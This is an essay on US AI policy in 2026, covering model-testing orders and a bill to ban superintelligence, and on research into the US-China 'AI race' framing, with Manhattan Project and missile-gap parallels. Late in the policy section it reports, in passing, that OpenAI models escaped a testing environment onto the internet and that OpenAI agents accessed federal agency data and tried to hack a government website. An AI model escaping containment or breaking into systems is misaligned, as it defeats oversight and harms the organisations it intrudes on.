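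Kupor argued instead that fixed rules would soon be outdated and have unintended consequences. He told Axios that the worst thing would be to "assume a static set of knowledge". The trouble with counting training operations showed that he is right about fixed technical thresholds, and this is a good reason to keep technical details out of a statute. But it is a rather weak reason for making the whole procedure optional, because Congress could make testing compulsory and let an agency keep updating the tests. The June order already keeps its rule from going out of date by letting the head of the NSA decide where the threshold lies.

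Trump seemed to be between the two camps. In a television interview broadcast on 8 November, he said he didn't "mind guardrails" as long as they didn't leave the country "in a deep second position". In September he had said that America was well ahead of China. If so, it could spend a month on testing and still be ahead, and the fear of coming second would be a reason to keep reviews short, not to skip them. The argument against testing would be much stronger if the lead were only a few weeks.

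### The bill to ban superintelligence

On 23 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that went much further than anyone in the administration wanted. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence, and would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had clear rules and a way to review models. A person who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company could lose its right to exist. The sponsors compare the prison term to the penalties for illegally developing nuclear weapons.

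Sanders based his argument on what AI companies admit. "If the leaders acknowledge they are losing control," he said, it is irresponsible to let them make their products even more advanced. He feared a catastrophe on the scale of Chernobyl or a pandemic, and damage to democracy and the financial system. Casar criticized voluntary commitments based on a company's own view of the risk, saying this "is not how this works in any other industry".

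This is a strong argument against leaving the decision to the companies, and it doesn't depend on when AGI will arrive. We don't let an airline decide for itself whether a new aircraft is safe, and the aircraft's maker at least knows how it works.

Sanders and Casar's bill defines artificial superintelligence too broadly. Its first definition covers AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a wide range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. Its second covers AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Under the first definition, a system that only equals people would count as superintelligence, so the bill would ban AGI as well. If Chen and colleagues are right to argue in *Nature* that current language models already have human-level intelligence, it would also ban some products that millions of people use at work.

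By autumn, then, Washington was using several official or proposed terms for powerful AI, and two of them sounded almost the same.

| Term | What it covers | Does any exist? |
|---|---|---|
| "Super Intelligence" in the September order | Everything that US law calls AI | Yes, and has for decades |
| "Covered frontier model" in the June order | Models that pass a secret threshold for hacking ability | Very probably |
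| "Artificial superintelligence" in the bill | AI that equals people across a broad range of tasks, or could disempower humanity | Arguably |
| Superintelligence in its usual technical sense | AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks | Not on most accounts |

Sanders and Casar would also ban AI with certain "precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify its own functions. Few people can design such weapons, so the first ability is rare and worth banning. Deceiving humans is much easier. Any chatbot that can write a convincing scam email can do it in some sense, so regulators would need to decide how much deception, and of what kind, makes a model illegal.

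The other difficulty is China. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, opposed a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. The bill requires the new department to work with the State Department on agreements to ban superintelligence everywhere, and the sponsors also want export controls to help prevent its development abroad. But the American pause would begin before any agreement existed. Under the payoff argument for a race, a country should hold back without an agreement only if the shared danger is large and its rival is fairly likely to hold back too. Sanders plainly believes the danger is large. To seek Chinese restraint, he urged Trump to work with Xi Jinping on limits during Xi's visit to Washington that week.

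Some people who shared his worry wanted something less drastic. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, said the sponsors deserved credit but called for "a more measured approach". Ro Khanna, the leading Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wanted an agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards. Inspections would make restraint less risky, because each country could check whether the other was keeping its promise.

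In early December Sanders called AI a "national emergency" and again urged Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. The bill has not become law.

### What the public wants

Politicians on every side say they are answering public concern. Khanna said Americans were "deeply concerned" about AI's risks, and Kupor said the administration had to show that it took people's anxieties seriously. But people who are anxious about AI may want different policies, such as a ban if they fear losing their jobs or faster development if they fear China.

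Before signing the September order, Trump asked his followers on Truth Social to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". Stanciuc reports that 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to "super intelligence". The White House used this figure, but it is weak evidence of public opinion because the voters were followers of the president who chose to take part. Trump also didn't offer them the option of keeping the old name or ask whether anyone should build the technology.

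A useful poll would state the drawbacks of each policy. Many supporters of a ban on superintelligence might change their minds if the question said that China would keep developing it, and many opponents might change theirs if it said that developers don't know how to control superintelligence. If a question omits both points, a government learns very little from it about what voters would accept.

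### Why the administration changed course

The administration seems to have changed course much more because of a danger it could already see than because it had come to expect AGI soon. The June order is about hacking throughout, and it gives the main jobs to agencies that deal with computer security and financial stability. It doesn't mention the committee that Congress had told the Pentagon to set up six months earlier, which Trump could have used if he had been acting on a forecast of AGI.

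The dates also support this. The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts only slightly in August 2026 and didn't sharply shorten them until November, five months after the order. Mythos, by contrast, had demonstrated its capabilities only weeks before Trump first planned to sign the order.

Expectations about the future may still have mattered. In September Trump wrote of "rapidly advancing capabilities", and people who compare a technology to the Industrial Revolution presumably expect it to keep improving. On 4 December he said that AI "might be too super" at times and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that". Politics may also have been a reason, especially for the accord and the Force, which he announced a few weeks before the midterm elections. An accord with famous executives is a quick way to show voters that someone is dealing with the problem.

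It is easier to agree to act on visible dangers, because even Sacks's allies can accept that a model that breaks into banks is a security problem. In November, Britain's prime minister instead asked for a firm limit before AI begins to improve itself, which requires people to act on something that hasn't happened yet.

Washington's approach works well when the first accident is small enough to learn from. This is mostly true of hacking, because defenders can repair a system after an attack and prepare better for the next one. If an AI escapes control, the first accident may be too large for that. The June review also starts shortly before a company shares a model with outsiders, when the company may already have been using it in its own research for months. The OpenAI models that got onto the internet in July escaped from a testing environment. In late September, Nextgov reported that OpenAI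 agents had accessed data at the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission and had tried to hack an Education Department website.

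## 2025 and 2026: research on where the race framing comes from and what it does

In autumn 2026 President Trump's advisers disagreed about testing AI models, but by one adviser's account they all wanted America to win. Biden's officials and the commission that Congress created in 2018 had also talked about a lead over China. Researchers have studied who promotes this race framing, who gains from it and whether it changes what governments do. They have learned a lot about who gains, but much less about the effect on governments.

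### What a racer has to believe

In September 2025 Amadori and colleagues sorted experts' published statements about advanced AI into three doctrines. Under the dominance doctrine, whoever builds superintelligence first can easily defeat everyone else. Under the extinction doctrine, people lose control of superintelligence and either die out or permanently lose power. Under the replacement doctrine, AI takes over much of people's work, but economies and the balance between states remain recognisable.

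People who think AI could give its makers dominance and people who think it could cause human extinction agree that it could soon become overwhelmingly powerful. They disagree about whether its makers could control it. Anyone who races for dominance therefore has to believe both that an AI system could defeat every army on Earth and that its makers would still control it.

The paper relies on quotations its authors chose, so it can't show how common each view is, and they say that many experts hedge. Andrea Miotti, a co-author, also co-wrote a plan that Rendall and colleagues list among the calls for limits on superintelligence. The doctrines also describe experts' views better than officials' views. In 2025 the White House badly wanted to win the AI race, but mostly so that the world would buy American AI, and that goal requires only the replacement doctrine.

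The dominance doctrine is useful for raising money. Amadori and colleagues quote an Anthropic investor pitch saying that companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles", so an investor who believed it would have to buy now. But in January 2026 the head of Google DeepMind said China was just months behind, according to Bloomberg's *Tech Chiefs at Davos Highlight AI’s Power as a Geopolitical Tool* (2026).

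Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, explains why such promises can last so long. Ordinary hype ends when a product disappoints, but "deep hype" is the promise of a transformed civilisation at some vague future time, so nobody can check it yet, and investors can each imagine their own use for the result. Rivalry with China fits this account well, because nobody can yet check what a Chinese AGI would do.

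This paper is theoretical and draws on statements by leading promoters of AGI. It doesn't compare them with bold promises that came true, and a correct forecast of a distant technology would look just like deep hype until the technology arrived. Belsunces Gonçalves also writes that AGI lacks "technical feasibility", a claim that was disputable in August 2025 and is much harder to defend after the advances of 2026.

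### What companies asked for

In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars in public money to compete. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* retells this story, which the *New Yorker* first reported. China's published 2017 plan mentions general AI once, in a list of research topics.

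The article, by Yi-Ling Liu, draws on *When the chips are down*, an April 2026 paper that Liu wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim. The paper traces the race argument through testimony, advertisements, lobbying, government contracts and officials' careers. In 2018, for example, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting work on facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese companies. In 2024 a website that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for warned that SB 1047, a Californian bill requiring safety tests of powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI".

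In early 2025 the White House invited comments on its planned AI strategy. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes the companies' comments. The table also includes Nvidia's public position on chips, as Liu describes it.

| Company | What it wanted | How it used the race |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Relief from state AI laws, a voluntary partnership with the federal government, and looser copyright rules | China's Communist Party is "determined to overtake us by 2030" |
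| Google | Federal law that overrides state laws on frontier models | Policy will decide a "global AI competition" |
| Anthropic | More energy, fewer barriers to deployment, and a federal ability to assess powerful models | Developers may have to move abroad, and authoritarian regimes are courting them |
| Nvidia | Fewer limits on selling chips abroad | America wins by sharing its technology with the world |

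OpenAI invoked China in every proposal it made. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* describes how companies first cited the race as a reason for government to leave them alone, and later as a reason for government to support them.

The companies disagree about which policy would keep America ahead. Anthropic wants tighter controls on chip exports, and Nvidia calls the controls misguided. Each position suits the company that holds it, since Nvidia sells the chips and Anthropic competes with Chinese companies that train models on them.

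Liu and the other researchers show that companies had motives and access, but not that they had influence. The Pentagon's request for AI money rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, while Palantir and Scale AI were calling for more spending to counter China. But Russia invaded Ukraine and OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same period, so the Pentagon might have wanted the money anyway. Several of Trump's AI advisers came from technology investors or AI companies, but he may have appointed them because he already agreed with them.

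Hashim edits Transformer, whose main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funded two of the research groups that Liu says shaped Biden's policy. Liu discloses this. Hashim is also the expert Responsible Statecraft quotes as saying that lobbyists talk about China "because it works", so that article is not independent support for the paper.

The framing also came from outside companies. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, a review of academic and policy writing, finds that officials and pundits largely drive it because they see AI's military uses as a matter of national security. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, lists "AI nationalism" among the participants' shared beliefs. This is the belief that American companies build technology that promotes the country's values and interests. If lawmakers already believed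 this, companies didn't need to persuade them of it.

### When an interested source is right

A company's claim can be true even if the company gains from it. AI companies often know more than officials about how fast the technology is moving, because they see their own unreleased models and the attempts to steal them. If officials ignored everyone with something to gain, they would have very few experts left to ask.

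AI companies know much more about some subjects than others. OpenAI had good reasons for its views on what larger models would do, but no special access to the Chinese government's plans. Officials should therefore give more weight to a company's claims about its own technology, and check its claims about a rival country against sources that aren't seeking contracts or lighter regulation. Rendall and colleagues make a similar point, comparing the technology lobby to earlier groups that had privileged information, benefited from competitive policies, and exaggerated foreign threats.

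Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom they quote, says that US-associated actors have "almost entirely constructed and promoted" the story that China is racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance. Abiri quotes a computer scientist who called AI a "strategic commanding height for competition among major powers" in the *People's Daily*. Both can be right, because a state can compete hard in AI without expecting superintelligence to decide who wins.

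### Whether dropping rules makes a country safer

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, accepts for the sake of argument that there is a race and asks whether deregulation helps a country win it. The case for deregulation, which Abiri calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", holds only if speed produces a lasting lead, rules greatly slow developers, and the extra speed makes the country safer on balance.

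Abiri reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. If leads disappear that quickly, a government that gives up safety rules to gain one seems to get little in return. But a government with a tiny lead also has more reason to worry about each month of delay. Abiri's argument is strongest if a country that falls behind can catch up as easily as its rival did, which might not be true in an intelligence explosion.

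The evidence that rules don't slow innovation much comes largely from environmental regulation. One review that Abiri cites found generally small effects on competitiveness. But carmakers plan years ahead, while AI companies release models every few months, so the same delay could hurt an AI company more.

In the third part, which is mostly a forecast, Abiri expects deregulation to worsen disinformation and cyberattacks in the near term, then spread the ability to make biological weapons, and eventually produce AGI that nobody controls. These risks are good reasons for a country to regulate its own developers, but they give less support to the claim that regulation would make the country secure, because American rules don't bind developers in China.

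Abiri also presents the opposing view in an extreme form, in which every month of extra speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk. Few politicians say this. Senator Ted Cruz attacked "European-style regulations", which did not rule out other kinds, and Democrats argued that good guardrails would help America lead.

Abiri finds a similar pattern in China. In 2023 regulators dropped a plan to license all generative AI services in advance, but kept security assessments and strict rules on content. Abiri admits that the evidence is more circumstantial than in the American case, because the Chinese government deliberates in private. A wish for economic growth would explain the change just as well.

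### The German bomb

American officials often cite the Manhattan Project as a race that the country won. German scientists split the uranium atom in 1938, and the physicist Leo Szilard, a refugee from Hitler's Europe, feared that Germany would build a bomb first. So he helped Albert Einstein write to President Roosevelt in 1939. Fear of a German monopoly brought many other scientists into the project, including some who hated the idea of such a weapon.

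But Germany was never close to building an atomic bomb. In 1942 its army concluded that the research wouldn't produce a weapon in time for the war and handed it to civilians. The Americans learned this in late 1944, when a scientific intelligence mission captured German papers in Strasbourg. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos after hearing that the Germans had given up, but nearly everyone else stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, the first test took place in July, and the United States dropped two bombs on Japan in August.

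Starting the project was reasonable given what people knew in 1939. Szilard was right about the physics but wrong about the rival, as an AI company might be today. But the project continued after its original reason had gone, when it had a budget, a huge workforce, an almost finished weapon and another enemy.

### The missile gap

In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American intelligence predicted that the Soviets could have hundreds of such missiles within a few years. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, gave some of the highest estimates. John F. Kennedy came to office promising to close the "missile gap", according to the Institute for Global Affairs' *Don't Mind the Missile Gap* (2024).

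The missile gap was in America's favour. Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters so within weeks of the inauguration in 1961. By September, intelligence analysts, who now had satellite photographs, put the Soviet total at 10 to 25 launchers. Kennedy still sped up the missile programmes, and the United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Soviet leaders knew how far behind they were, which was probably one of their reasons for putting missiles in Cuba in 1962.

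Belfield and Ruhl (2022), in *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, argue that mistaken fears like these led the United States to rush weapons it didn't necessarily need. They borrow the political scientist Charles Glaser's term "suboptimal arming" for a build-up that fits a state's security situation badly. They chose cases that support a warning, and a fair count would also include threats that governments underestimated. They do accept that vigilance is critical and that China and Russia pose real threats.

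### Where AGI differs

Governments ran the bomb and missile programmes, but *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) points out that companies have the strongest motives and the greatest ability to build powerful AI systems in the United States. Unlike the Air Force, which was part of the government it advised, AI companies answer to investors. They also make the products that their warnings about China are supposed to justify.

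Capability is also harder to measure. Satellites can photograph missile launchers and data centres, but the photographs don't show what the models inside a data centre can do. Officials do have one advantage over their predecessors in 1961, because they can download and test China's open models, though not the models that laboratories keep private.

The race to build the atomic bomb also had a clear finish line, a test explosion in the desert. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) notes that no two companies or experts define "smart" in the same way. This makes the race argument unusually durable. Germany's defeat ended the fear of a German bomb, and satellite photographs ended honest belief in the missile gap. No comparable event could show that the AI race was over, so a company can ask for lighter rules on the same grounds every year.

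In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposes measures that would help keep a government AGI project from continuing through momentum, as the Manhattan Project did in 1945. Nobody on the Manhattan Project had the job of asking whether it should stop once the Germans had. She thinks it essential to stop autocratic states from using AI to dominate the world, but wants any government AGI project to keep the option of giving up. It would have formal checkpoints, a board of technical experts with the power to block training, and a division that tracks rivals' progress.

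### The defence of the framing

By the time a government has good evidence of a rival's programme, it may be too late to respond. In 1939 Szilard couldn't have proved that Germany was building a bomb. If he had waited for proof and Germany had succeeded, the mistake would have been far worse than an unnecessary project. This is the best argument for acting on a suspicion. It is strongest for cheap or reversible steps, such as spying, securing laboratories and planning, and weaker for a crash programme that could push the rival into starting one.

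Fear of a rival also leads legislatures to spend money. After Sputnik, the United States created the Advanced Research Projects Agency, which later paid for the network that grew into the internet and for much early AI research. Members of Congress used competition with China to argue for the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. Chip factories and research are useful even if the fear turns out to be exaggerated, but removing a safety rule brings little benefit if there was no race.

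The rivalry may also be real even if there is no race to AGI. R Street Institute's *America Can Still Lose the AI Race* warns that China will build "the foundations for a future AI-infused world" as other countries turn away from American technology. AEI's *How China Is Meddling in America's AI Debate* cites OpenAI's finding that Chinese users of ChatGPT produced social media comments blaming data centres for higher electricity prices. OpenAI has an interest in this finding because it wants to build data centres, but it also holds the account records. Even if the operation was real, it isn't evidence about whether data centres raise voters' bills.

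### How to tell whether the framing changes policy

Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, told Liu that there was an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". A study that counted successful proposals might seem to confirm this even if the word had no effect. If, to use invented numbers, popular proposals passed 60% of the time and unpopular ones 20%, whether or not they mentioned China, and lobbyists mostly added China to the popular ones, then proposals that mentioned China would pass more often.

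| | Mention China | Of these, pass | Don't mention China | Of these, pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular proposals | 40 | 24 | 10 | 6 |
| Unpopular proposals | 10 | 2 | 40 | 8 |
| All proposals | 50 | 26 (52%) | 50 | 14 (28%) |

Proposals that mention China pass almost twice as often as those that don't, though mentioning China had no effect on whether they passed. To measure the argument's effect, researchers need cases where they can see what would have happened without it.

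The race argument does not always succeed. In 2025, supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI regulation warned of losing to China. The House passed the ban, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, but his main stated objection was that it singled out the largest models and might give the public a false sense of security. The China argument may have mattered to him in private, but his veto is not evidence that it did.

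The race framing has accompanied both controls on chips and a decision to resume selling some of them to China. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* attributes American controls on AI technology largely to ideas such as the belief that whoever reaches something like AGI first will win. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) describes how the Trump administration, whose strategy had "Winning the Race" on its cover, resumed sales of some Nvidia chips to China. Beliefs about other questions, such as whether AGI was near, must have made the difference. The framing could still have narrowed the choice by leading officials to compare policies only by how well they would beat China.

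Better evidence would come from observing the same people before and after they hear the argument. The investor Marc Andreessen says that policymakers who favour regulating AI change their minds when he brings up China, according to Responsible Statecraft. He is not a neutral source, and the policymakers may have agreed with him out of politeness. But researchers could test his claim by randomly assigning congressional staff to read a proposal with or without a paragraph on China, then asking how they would advise their bosses.

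Earlier drafts can also help show whether the race framing changed a rule. In his June 2026 order, which he had postponed for fear of endangering the American lead, Trump asked for 30 days of access to new models, down from 90 in an earlier draft. This is some of the best public evidence that the framing weakened a particular rule. It would be stronger if records showed that the cut came after the China argument and that nobody had already made it for another reason, such as complaints about cost.

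The framing may have its largest effect in China. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect", in which American controls and Chinese countermeasures lead to further escalation. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports a similar warning from a group of British experts, who think the framing's accuracy matters less than its power to become self-fulfilling. Direct evidence is scarce. Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House published its 2025 strategy, and recalls a Chinese participant saying that the strategy's opening line about global dominance made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. Records of Chinese officials rejecting a particular safeguard because of the strategy would be much stronger evidence, but Beijing doesn't publish them.
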